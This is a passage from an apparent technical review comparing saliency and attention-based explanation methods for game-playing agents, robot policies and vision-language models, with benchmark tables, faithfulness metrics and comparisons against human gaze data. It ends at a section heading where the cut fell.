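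The text tokens include some that carry no instruction. When Shi, Ren and colleagues hid only the words of the instruction from π0.5's movement tokens, success fell by just 1.3 percentage points. Much of the collapse on LIBERO-10 therefore seems to come from losing the tokens that mark the beginning and end of the text. The network may use those tokens as storage, as it may use blank patches, but the study did not test this.

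Knockout results can also mislead. When Shi, Ren and colleagues stopped π0.5's image and text tokens from attending to each other while the model was building its representation of the scene, success on LIBERO-10 fell from 93.5% to zero. When they also stopped the movement tokens from attending to the text, success rose to 71.5%. Blocking the text presumably helped because text tokens that had received no information from the image were disrupting the movement tokens. The first result alone would have wrongly suggested that the robot cannot do these tasks unless image and text tokens exchange information. The researchers caution that a knockout shows only what is necessary under that particular intervention.

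They also covered parts of the camera image, which tests regions instead of connections. Replacing the target object with background lowered π0.5's average success by 76 percentage points. Painting the object black lowered success by 46 points, perhaps because a black shape still shows where the object is. OpenVLA lost 48 points when the target was removed and 69 points, nearly all of its success, when the robot's body was removed. Yet OpenVLA's attention overlapped slightly more with the objects than π0.5's did (0.150 against 0.138). For both models, the attention maps located the relevant parts of the image but didn't show which parts each model needed.

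### Weighting a robot's attention by gradients

Rollout cannot be applied to a policy like Evo-1 without changes. Evo-1's language model has square attention matrices, but in the part that generates movements, 50 movement tokens attend to 1,025 context tokens, and the resulting rectangular matrices cannot be multiplied together. This part also runs 32 times for each batch of movements, gradually refining random noise, and computes new attention weights each time.

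Agrawal and colleagues' method, GRAF-VLA, weights the attention *A* of each head and layer by its gradient *G* and drops the negative results:

$$\Gamma = \text{ReLU}(G \odot A)$$

It then does the following:

1. Combine the heads of each layer, giving more weight to heads whose attention coincides with large positive gradients.
2. Combine the layers, favouring those with large gradients and, to an adjustable degree, later ones.
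3. For the language model, accumulate relevance from layer to layer with an identity term, much as in rollout.
4. For the movement part, add up the layers at each refinement step and average over the 32 steps.
5. Put both results on a common scale and mix them, with 90% of the weight on the language model.

A single backward pass computes all the gradients. Dropping the negative values, as Grad-CAM also does, hides evidence against the output and so loses part of the advantage that Liu and colleagues found in gradients.

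The tests rank the image patches at each new observation, hide the top ones or keep only those, and let the robot act on what remains. Agrawal and colleagues ran 10 episodes for each of the 50 Meta-World tasks at each setting, and did similar tests on LIBERO. They compared GRAF-VLA with random patches and with raw attention, adapted from AGVP, a method designed to discard unneeded image tokens. One version of raw attention uses only the early layers and the other uses all of them. The table gives some of the success rates in percent. If a ranking is good, the success rate should be low when its top patches are hidden and high when only they remain.

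| Test | Random | Raw attention, early layers | Raw attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, hide top 10% | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, hide top 30% | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World, keep top 30% | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Meta-World, keep top 50% | 29.6 | 41.4 | 24.8 | 56.6 |
| LIBERO, hide top 10% | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, keep top 30% | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
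| LIBERO, keep top 70% | 80.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 86.0 |

On Meta-World, a robot given only the 30% of patches that GRAF-VLA ranks highest succeeded nearly half the time, about twice as often as with the best version of raw attention. Patches chosen by raw attention over all layers did slightly worse than random ones. Raw weights seem most misleading in the later layers, which fits the idea that positions there no longer represent their own patches.

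The order partly reverses on LIBERO, where raw attention from the early layers does better when few patches are hidden or kept. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that LIBERO's second camera lets the policy make up for patches missing from the first, but they leave this for later work.

They also measured how much hiding patches changes the robot's next planned actions, without letting it carry them out. Hiding the patches ranked highest by raw attention mostly had the larger effect, even on Meta-World. Hiding its top 40% of patches shifted the actions by 19.0, against 18.1 for GRAF-VLA. This agrees with Kim and Park's finding that the inputs with the largest effect on the next movement are not always the ones the task depends on. Which method is more faithful therefore depends on the measure. Raw attention is slightly better at finding what changes the immediate action, while GRAF-VLA is much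 better, on one benchmark, at finding what the robot needs to finish the task.

Some of that lead may come from tuning. Agrawal and colleagues chose GRAF-VLA's settings by running the same kind of test on 50 Meta-World tasks, with different random seeds, but kept the published settings for raw attention. Raw attention also weighted the language model and the movement part equally, while GRAF-VLA weighted them 90 to 10. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the improvement to the gradients and the attention in the movement part, which is plausible given Liu and colleagues' results. Confirming this would require running raw attention with GRAF-VLA's mixture of layers and parts, so that only the gradients differed.

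## Measured comparisons between the families

As the Evo-1 results showed, the ranking of methods depends on the test used, and some common tests closely resemble the way one family makes its maps.

### Hiding and revealing pixels

To draw a deletion curve, a tester hides the pixels that a map ranks highest, runs the network, hides the next batch and continues until nothing is left. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from a fully hidden image and reveals the highest-ranked pixels first, so the output should rise quickly. The usual score is the area under the curve, which for K equal steps is roughly

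$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_k)$$

where xₖ is the image after step k. A low score is good for deletion and a high score is good for insertion.

Both curves depend on what fills the hidden parts. For the three-patch agent, suppose one map ranks the ball first and the paddle second, while another reverses them. Revealing the patches on a black screen gives an average output of 2.40 for the ball-first map and 1.93 for the paddle-first map. On a grey screen with a brightness of 0.5, the averages are 2.57 and 2.60, so the paddle-first map scores higher. An occlusion map made with black patches would rank the ball first and one made with grey patches would rank the paddle first, so each would score higher than the other on the test that uses its own colour.

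The deletion metric particularly favours perturbation methods, because a perturbation map already measures how hiding a region changes the output. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, left deletion out of their comparison because they felt it was too similar to the way these maps are made. Deletion also favours integrated gradients when their baseline matches the values used to fill the deleted regions.

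### Retraining, scrambling and editing the game

A network may react oddly to a partly hidden image because it never saw one in training. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed hiding the pixels marked as important in every training image, training a new network on the altered images and measuring how much accuracy drops. The new network has seen hidden pixels in training, but the test measures what it can learn rather than what the old network used. For example, even if a map correctly shows that a Pong agent uses the ball, hiding the ball may hardly hurt a new agent, which can learn to follow the opponent's paddle.

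Shi and colleagues used the reverse test for SSINet and TSCI. In this test, a new agent receives only the marked pixels, which favours trained masks.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and redrew the map each time. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned, and some popular methods failed this check. Passing it proves much less, since a map can change a lot and still be wrong. Huber and colleagues therefore use the check only to find methods that do not work at all.

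Yona and Greenfeld objected in 2021 that some of the failures may come from the tasks rather than the methods. If an image contains one bright object on a plain background, a trained network and a scrambled one may both respond mainly to the object, so similar maps for the two networks could both be right.

Raw attention maps also do poorly on the check. Attention weights depend only on the layers up to the attention layer, so scrambling the output layer doesn't change the raw attention map for a given image. Gradient and perturbation maps depend on the output, so they normally change. This seems a fair objection to using raw attention to explain the output.

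A tester can also edit the game instead of the picture, by moving an enemy or a row of bricks in the game's memory and letting the game draw the new screen, so that the network receives an ordinary image. This test does not favour any method of calculating a map, although it suits object-level explanations best. It requires a game whose state can be edited, and it checks one interpretation at a time rather than scoring a whole ranking of pixels.

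### Perturbation maps and the filling

Huber and colleagues used insertion and scrambled weights to compare five perturbation methods: occlusion, the blur method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, SARFA, RISE and LIME. Their four Q-learning agents played Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. The agents use an old design, but the benchmark still clearly shows how much the choice of filling matters.

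For 1,000 screens per game, they revealed 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the input. They filled the hidden parts with either black pixels or random noise, and measured either the Q-value of the chosen action or its advantage over the other actions. They tuned each method beforehand, trying 4,918 combinations of settings on sets of ten screens. The tuning used the same insertion measure as the final test, so every method was set up to do well on it, but the results are somewhat optimistic.

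The table gives the average areas for Frostbite, where higher is better. The last column is for maps of random numbers.

| Filling and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Best LIME version | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Black, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Noise, Q-value | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
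| Noise, advantage | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

With a black filling, occlusion was best at finding what the Q-value depends on, and SARFA was best at finding what the advantage depends on. This fits SARFA's design, which ignores changes that affect every action equally. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the score display, which is useful for judging how well the game is going but of little use for choosing a move. The other methods regularly highlighted it.

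With a noise filling, most methods did no better than random maps. When Huber and colleagues switched the occlusion patches from black to grey, the Q-value result with the noise filling rose from 0.56 to 3.54, and the result with the black filling fell to about the level of a random map, much as in the three-patch example. Blurring was supposed to avoid this dependence on colour, but blur-based maps also did well only with the noise filling. Breakout was an exception to most of these patterns, and LIME did best there on most measures.

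Huber and colleagues' description of SARFA sets the relevance term K to D, the change in the proportions of the other actions, instead of 1/(1 + D). That would reward the changes that SARFA is meant to penalise. This may be only a slip in the text, but it could affect SARFA's results, so the code is worth checking before relying on them.

Randomising the output layer's weights changed the blur method's maps only a little, which revealed a flaw in the method. Replacing the blur with black made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of summing the changes across all actions, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer. Puri and colleagues had already criticised the sum over all actions on other grounds, and this result was the first computational evidence for their objection.

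LIME failed one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares edges. This probably doesn't indicate a flaw in LIME, because its superpixels have hard borders that stay in the same places whatever the network has learned.

### Attention against gradients

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, compared attention with gradients on two agents, one transformer-based and one recurrent, that follow written directions through photographed buildings. They scored the words of the instruction, not regions of the image, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about attention maps.

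These agents remember what they have read. Erasing "living room" at the third step may have no effect if the agent used the words at the first. Chen and colleagues therefore erased the top-ranked words from the start, forced the agent along its original route and compared its choice at the step they wanted to explain. They erased as many words as human annotators had marked on average, about 4 in the short instructions of the R2R dataset and 26 in the longer ones of RxR. These are the percentages of decisions that changed in buildings the agents had not seen in training, where higher is better:

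| Word scores from | R2R, transformer | R2R, recurrent | RxR, transformer | RxR, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 28.7 | 21.3 | 47.2 | 38.5 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 29.4 | 26.7 | 49.7 | 43.2 |
| Plain gradient | 36.3 | 25.1 | 54.5 | 48.3 |
| Gradient × input | 35.4 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 76.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 36.0 | 38.6 | 50.1 | 67.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1 | 49.4 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

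Integrated gradients came first or second everywhere, and raw attention came last or nearly last. Chen and colleagues conclude that attention does not faithfully explain either agent. They also tested the words that annotators had marked as the reason for each decision. These were not the words the transformer relied on most on R2R, since erasing them changed 36.7% of its decisions, while erasing the same number of words chosen by integrated gradients changed 49.1%.

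The evidence against attention is a little weaker than it looks in the table. For the transformer, Chen and colleagues took weights only from the last attention module. There is no result for randomly chosen words, so attention could be a mediocre guide or a useless one. Integrated gradients may also have had an advantage, because its baseline was an instruction consisting entirely of padding, which is close to what the agent receives when words are erased.

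In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested ten methods on three vision transformers that classify images, and included random maps in the comparison. On four common measures based on removing pixels step by step, random maps did about as well as some of the advanced methods and beat a few of them, which casts doubt on these measures. In one example, removing the top 30% of pixels eliminated almost all the model's confidence, whichever map was used to rank them. The remaining steps then added nearly the same amount to every method's score.

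The ranking of methods also depended on which pixels were removed first. Integrated gradients were the best method on three measures that remove the most important pixels first, and the worst on the one that removes the least important first.

Wu and colleagues propose hiding one group of pixels at a time. They sort the pixels by score into ten equal groups, replace each group with the image's average colour and record how far the model's confidence drops. If sᵢ is the total score of group i, with i = 1 the highest, the result is

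$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}$$

Here σᵢⱼ is 1 if hiding group i lowers confidence at least as much as hiding group j, and −1 otherwise. F ranges from −1 to 1, and a random map scores about 0. For the three-patch agent with black replacements, the scores (2.0, 0.6, 0) give F = 1. The plain gradient map (0, 1, 0) gives F = 0 because it correctly ranks the paddle above the score display but wrongly ranks it above the ball.

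On the ImageNet photographs, the results changed with the number of groups:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |

Weighting attention by gradients helped more than combining layers. With ten groups, adding gradients to the last layer alone raised the score from 0.184 to 0.378. Gradients also made attention much more reliable in Liu and colleagues' faithfulness violation test.

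Integrated gradients, which clearly did best in navigation, scored below raw attention here unless there were 20 groups. Part of the disagreement must come from the tests, since integrated gradients also did very well on Wu and colleagues' standard measures. Hiding one group at a time also raises the same problem as the two interchangeable pellets. If two groups show the same dog, a map that correctly marks both may lose points, because hiding either group leaves the dog visible in the other.

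Wu and colleagues report that their measure correlates only weakly with the standard ones (0.18 to 0.22) and take this as a sign that it captures something the others miss. A low correlation shows only that it measures something different. The near-zero score for random maps is better evidence, though it follows partly from how they constructed the formula.

### Do the 2026 results agree?

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, checked beforehand that a known region matters to the model. They started with X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings, and asked six models whether each finding was present. They kept a case only if it passed three checks:

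1. The model answers correctly.
2. The answer flips when an image-editing model removes the finding from the box.
3. The answer stays the same when the editor changes the area outside the box.

This left 1,880 cases with direct answers and 2,060 in which the model reasoned step by step first. Xiong and colleagues then turned the maps from 11 existing methods into boxes and measured their overlap with the experts' boxes in the same way as Network Dissection. No method did well. Their main results use one fixed brightness threshold for turning maps into boxes, but they also tuned the threshold for each method and model on 144 separate questions. For direct answers, the average overlaps were:

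| Method | Fixed threshold | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from single heads | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.2% | 26.4% |
| Occlusion | 20.4% | 25.8% |

Occlusion has a clear lead with a fixed threshold, but the three families nearly tie when the thresholds are tuned, so most of that lead came from how bright a pixel had to be to count. Even the tuned results are poor. In another of Xiong and colleagues' experiments, very broad boxes that contained 99.8% of the experts' area scored 27.7%, so marking almost the whole image would do slightly better than any of the three families.

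The 2026 results agree with the older studies that attention is a poor guide without further processing, but they do not support the large lead that integrated gradients had in navigation. The evidence for gradient weighting is also mixed. One gradient-weighted method came second in Wu and colleagues' ImageNet test with ten groups, but with a fixed threshold it marked nearly the entire X-ray. The robot results for GRAF-VLA, also from 2026, are more favourable to gradient weighting, although raw attention from early layers sometimes beat it on LIBERO.

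Xiong and colleagues' own perturbation method, MedFocus, scored 37.9%. It blacks out named anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, one region or group of regions at a time, and reports the one whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's answer. The test suits MedFocus because the researchers chose the cases by editing boxed regions, and MedFocus outputs boxes around similar regions. A map that marked only the edge of an enlarged heart would overlap little with the box, even if the edge were all the model used. The three checks show that something inside the box is necessary, but not that the model uses the whole box.

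### Testing what people read into the maps

These benchmarks score the maps themselves, whereas Atrey and colleagues tested the explanations that people base on them. They collected 46 claims from a search of 90 papers. All 46 equated salient areas with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour. One such explanation was that a racing agent recognised the time of day from the background colour and was preparing for a new race.

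Of the three claims with further evidence, one was based on a perturbation map and two on object saliency. The researchers had edited the image for two of these claims and had only collected more maps for the third. None of the claims based on gradient or attention maps had further evidence.

Some claims were impossible to test. For example, it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in a fixed form that includes the salient thing, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the resulting behaviour. They tested three such claims by editing the games Breakout and Amidar. The agents had no memory, and the saliency maps came from gradients, blurring and object saliency.

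The claim about Breakout was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, and the evidence was that a gap in the bricks was highly salient. If the claim is right, the salience should follow the gap when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the gap became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

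In Amidar, the salience of the score display suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: fixing it, making it count down, setting it to random numbers and resetting it to zero at intervals. Rewards changed in all four cases, usually because the agent died early, but the salience of the display stayed close to its original course. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

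The last claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. Measurements across 1,000 frames mostly did not support this. One of the five enemies showed a weak correlation between closeness and salience (0.28), but when the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, no correlation was larger than 0.07.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. A map can suggest a hypothesis, but an experiment has to test it. The three cases support this in different ways. The tunnel map may have been accurate, but generalising from it was a mistake, because an agent can react to a gap in one place and ignore it in another. The score map correctly showed that the display mattered, since changing the display harmed play, but the level of salience did not show how much harm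 each change would do. In the enemies case, people saw a pattern that was barely present in the maps. The experiments did not include attention maps, but nothing about attention weights would prevent the same mistakes.

The 2021 objections from Shi and colleagues do little to weaken this conclusion. Atrey and colleagues had already said that repeated edits would work poorly on agents with memory, because these agents can remember earlier observations, though the researchers expected parts of the method to carry over. This limitation doesn't change the results for agents without memory.

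The objection about human inspection does not apply to the Amidar results, because the researchers compared the agent's reward with the values in the map, and neither depends on anyone's opinion of where the agent should look. If a map only shows which regions matter, it also cannot support the forty claims about why an agent acted as it did. Shi and colleagues tested TSCI by hiding parts of frames and measuring the return, which is close to what Atrey and colleagues advise.

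### Saliency by object, checked against behaviour

Beylier and colleagues designed their study partly in answer to Atrey and colleagues' criticisms. They measure an object's salience by adding up the relevance of its pixels:

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

Rₖ is the relevance of unit k in the last hidden layer to the network's output, and Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the relevance of pixel p to that unit. S contains the units that account for 90% of the total relevance, and X is the fixed set of 50 images.

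The most convincing result comes from Breakout, where Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. With all four, salience moved early in training from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle, before the agents' game scores improved much. The bricks later ended up with about 60% of the salience for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, but about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

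The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the others played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and wall affected none of the agents. The object totals therefore distinguished agents that would fail after a change from those that would not, which Atrey and colleagues' salience values had failed to do in Amidar.

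One cause seems to be the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. With a small store, salience on the bricks fell to about 25%, and the DQN agents coped better with the new colour. The effect on QR-DQN was less clear.

In a custom version of Pong, a second ball received some salience even though it brought no reward. In 100 trials where the agents could reach only one of the balls, they did sometimes go for the unrewarded one. When hitting the second ball earned a point, both the salience and the agents' choices shifted to it.

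A simulated arm that had to press coloured buttons relied heavily on information about its own position, and the researchers suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons significantly more salience, but they performed far worse (−4.5 against 76.4).

The repeats with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring mostly supported these results. In Breakout and Space Invaders, all four methods separated the learning algorithms, and all four showed DQN and QR-DQN's reliance on bricks. They also agreed on which ball each group of Pong agents favoured. The differences were mostly in the amounts:

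- In the custom Pong games, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring put more than 60% of the salience on the background. Relevance propagation put much more on the objects.
- The same three methods gave the agent's score display in Pong more salience than relevance propagation did.
- SmoothGrad exaggerated the bricks for the A2C and PPO agents, perhaps because salience from the ball and score display spread into them.
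- For the moving buttons, plain gradients showed the same tendency as relevance propagation, but the difference was not significant.

Beylier and colleagues suggest that blurry maps let salience spill from the paddle onto the nearby score display. Another possible explanation is that relevance propagation weights each hidden unit by its relevance to the output, while the other three methods, as adapted here, do not. They measure effects on the hidden layer, so they may pick up whatever it represents, including things that hardly affect the action. Applying all four methods to the action itself would help to settle this.

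The object totals also depend on object size. Doubling the ball's size substantially increased its salience even before the agent was trained. It is therefore safer to compare one object across agents than to compare different objects. Like object saliency, the method can miss anything that nobody listed, including relations such as the distance between two objects.

### The missing comparison

The table shows which families each study compared. Relevance propagation counts as gradient-based, as in Shi and colleagues' scheme.

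| Study | Tested on | Attention | Gradient | Perturbation | Trained mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Atari agents | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Atari agents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Navigation agents, words only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Image classifiers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Beylier and colleagues | Game agents and simulated bodies | No | Yes | Yes | No |
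| Xiong and colleagues | X-ray question answering | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these studies compares all the families on the same agents. The two that come closest are Shi and colleagues' study, which left out attention, and Xiong and colleagues' study, whose models answer questions but do not act. The best evidence comparing attention with perturbation on the same game-playing agent is still Mott and colleagues' comparison of a few pictures by eye. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the image side of their navigation agents.

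In a fairly small but useful study, researchers could train SSINet on an agent with built-in attention and apply gradient and perturbation methods to the same frames. They could then move or remove objects in the game and see which method's pixel scores, added up over each object, best predict the changes in the agent's actions and return. They could also test embedding maps and named features, which produce no pixel scores. For example, if a map of the agent's states suggests that a collected diver matters, adding a diver should change what the agent does.

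Robot policies such as π0.5 would also be suitable. They already contain attention layers, and researchers can move the objects in simulated benchmarks such as LIBERO.

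## Comparison with human gaze and tests with users

Researchers can also check whether a map marks the places where a human player looks, or test whether it helps people understand the agent. The first method measures plausibility and the second measures usefulness, but an unfaithful map could do well on both.

### Atari-HEAD and the usual scores

Most gaze comparisons for game-playing agents rely on *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of eye movements and key presses recorded from four amateur players over 117 hours and 20 Atari games. The eye tracker's average error was about 0.6 cm on a screen 65 cm wide.

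At the games' normal speed of 60 frames per second, players react 15 to 18 frames late, so a recording would pair each action with the wrong screen. To avoid this, the researchers paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. Holding a key down ran the game at 20 frames per second. Players had time to look around before a difficult move, and they scored much higher than in earlier recordings, but their gaze may differ from gaze at full speed.

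Several scores measure how well a map s matches the recorded gaze. Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the places where the player looked:

$$\text{NSS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i}\sum_i f_i\,\frac{s_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here fᵢ is the number of times the player's gaze rested on pixel i. A random map scores about 0. For the three-patch agent, the faithful map (2.0, 0.6, 0) becomes (1.35, −0.32, −1.03), which scores 0.93 if a player looks at the ball three times and the paddle once. The same map of the same agent scores only 0.16 if the player looks twice at the ball and twice at the score display.

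Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which t-SNE minimises, measures the mismatch between a map and human gaze, so lower is better. Here it mainly penalises a map for missing places where people look. If the gaze is split equally between the ball and the paddle, a map that weights all three patches equally scores 0.41, while a map with 98% of its weight on the ball and 1% on each of the other patches scores 1.62.

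The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a pixel the player looked at has a higher map value than one the player did not look at, so 0.5 is chance. A map that always marks the centre can score well because players often look there. Shuffled AUC corrects for this by drawing the comparison pixels from places where players looked in other frames.

### Built-in attention and gaze

Nikulin and colleagues computed these scores for their agents, which assign a weight to each position in the convolutional features. The table gives NSS for the coarse and crisp versions of their design and for the two earlier attention modules they tested. The last two rows give Zhang and colleagues' results for a simple measure of movement between frames and for a network trained to predict gaze.

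| Map | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse version | 0.51 | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.66 |
| Crisp version | 1.39 | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.80 | −0.23 |
| Earlier module (DAQN) | 1.34 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
| Earlier module (RS-PPO) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.78 |
| Movement between frames | 2.24 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 1.73 | 0.85 |
| Trained gaze predictor | 6.15 | 8.42 | 4.67 | 6.35 | 6.57 |

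The two studies prepared the gaze data differently, so only large differences between their rows are meaningful. Still, the attention maps score far below what a gaze predictor can reach, and in three of the five games the movement measure scored higher than all the attention maps.

Nikulin and colleagues rightly conclude that no model is clearly best. Their other conclusion, that every model beats random maps, does not fit their own figures. The crisp version has negative scores in two games, and the coarse version's shuffled AUC in Seaquest is 0.45, below chance.

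Similarity to human gaze is also a poor indicator of how well these agents play. In Breakout, the coarse version had the highest average score of the four, by a small margin, but its map was the least like human gaze.

### Gaze during training and before mistakes

Guo and colleagues made blur maps for agents trained with the PPO algorithm on six games. Agents often reach screens that good players never see, so the researchers compared the maps with gaze predicted by a network trained on Atari-HEAD. The network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with real gaze.

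The correlation between the agents' maps and predicted gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards. More than half of the final correlation was therefore present before training, probably because the untrained networks already responded to conspicuous objects.

During training, the agents' maps agreed more with human gaze as their game scores rose, with an average correlation of 0.81. Two quantities that both increase with training will correlate even if neither affects the other. The comparison across six other learning algorithms is better evidence, since agents with higher scores also tended to have more human-like maps, with an average correlation of 0.63.

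The maps were most like human gaze for agents with a discount factor γ of 0.9, where a point scored ten steps later counts about a third as much as an immediate one. In Breakout, their maps highlighted the ball. At γ = 0.9999 the maps highlighted the number of lives left, and at the usual 0.99 they highlighted both.

People rarely look at the lives counter because they can remember how many lives they have left. If the long-sighted agent does use the counter, a map that highlights it is correct despite its lower gaze score.

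Guo and colleagues also tried to use human gaze to diagnose agents' mistakes. They collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life, leaving out Freeway, which the agent played almost perfectly. If an agent's map differs from gaze more than usual in these frames, they suspect the agent failed to notice something important. If the map agrees with gaze, they suspect the agent noticed the right things but chose badly.

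In Montezuma's Revenge, agreement between the agents' maps and human gaze fell before mistakes, and one map missed an enemy that a person would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, agreement rose before mistakes. One Ms. Pac-Man agent ran into a nearby ghost even though its map highlighted the ghost, as human gaze would.

The diagnosis is plausible for individual frames, but the averages are harder to interpret. Just before a collision, the ghost and Pac-Man are close together, so gaze and map may match only because everything important is in one place. The researchers recommend using mismatches between map and gaze to form hypotheses, then testing these by changing the game.

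### Masks learned from human play

Eye tracking records only where people look. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to infer which visual features players use from the players' actions alone. They trained one network to mask a 21-by-21 grid of image features and another to predict the player's next action from what remained. A sparsity setting limited how much of the grid the mask could keep. During training, they filled the hidden parts with features from another, randomly chosen frame, which pushed the mask values towards 0 or 1.

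Researchers trained masks on Atari-HEAD players and, separately, on trained agents in the same six games. Predicting human actions required fewer features. Hiding the same share of the grid reduced prediction accuracy about twice as much for agents as for people, though the difference varied a lot between games.

To compare a mask m with predicted gaze g, they used

$$a = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sum_i m_i\, g_i$$

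where m̄ is the share of the grid that the mask keeps and g adds up to 1. A mask that keeps 4% of the grid and captures 15% of the predicted gaze scores 3.75, and a random mask scores about 1.

The human masks averaged 3.75, the agent masks 3.25, and a patch in the middle of the screen, the same size as the human mask, 2.92. The human masks did not differ significantly from the agent masks (p = 0.065) or the central patch (p = 0.159). In Enduro, the central patch scored 5.05 and the human masks 3.36. Much of the apparent agreement with gaze may therefore occur because important things tend to be near the centre.

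Krauss and Yairi then trained new agents on masked features. The scores below are averages over the six games, on a scale where random play is 0 and an agent that sees everything is 1:

| What the agent sees | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Human-action mask (16% of the grid on average) | 1.10 |
| The inverse of that mask | 0.68 |
| The 16% where people are most likely to look | 0.52 |

The gain of 0.10 over the agent that sees everything is not statistically significant (p = 0.238), and most of it comes from Ms. Pac-Man, where the relative score was 1.69. The average for the other five games was 0.98. The experiment still shows that agents can learn about as well from the masked features as from the full set.

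The masks may also hint to the agents what a person would do, in addition to showing what the person used. Krauss and Yairi trained the mask together with the network that predicts actions from it, and Jethani and colleagues found that masks trained this way can encode the answer. Such hints are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the inverse mask has the same outline and did much worse.

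### Why agreement with gaze is not faithfulness

The agents that saw only the likely gaze areas did worst, even though their mask came from competent players. This may be partly because the gaze mask was binary, while the human-action mask kept graded weights. Gaze also leaves out things that players need. Guo and colleagues note that players seldom look directly at their own character, although they must know where it is. They can see it in their peripheral vision or remember its position.

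In Enduro, the human-action masks included the player's own car, which lies outside the main gaze area. Krauss and Yairi suggest that players attend to the car without looking at it. They acknowledge that the car might instead help to predict actions even if players don't attend to it, and their data cannot separate the two explanations.

Even a complete record of human attention would not show what an agent attends to. Suppose a Pong player watches the ball while an agent follows the opponent's paddle, as Delfosse and colleagues' agents mostly did. A map that wrongly highlighted the ball would then match the player's gaze better than a faithful map of the agent would.

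In the most direct test, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models continue patterns of symbols, such as AAABAAA. In some attention heads, the weights concentrated on the symbol that stood out and shifted across patterns in the same way as human gaze.

When the researchers switched off 800 of these gaze-like heads in one model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while switching off 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%. Heads that favoured repeated symbols, the opposite of what gaze did, mattered more than random ones. This shows that attention weights can resemble gaze in a part of the network that contributes little to the answer, though it does not show that gaze-like attention is unimportant in agents that work from images.

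Comparisons with gaze also depend on which frames they include. The agent in *CR-Eyes* (2026) has to choose where to look in Atari games, so the word "gaze" applies to it more literally. Over whole episodes, people mostly looked at the centre and the agent at the upper left, where its character starts. The agent's episodes were shorter, so how far each player got could partly explain this difference. Systematic differences remained after the researchers cut the human episodes to the same average length.

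### Do saliency maps help people understand an agent?

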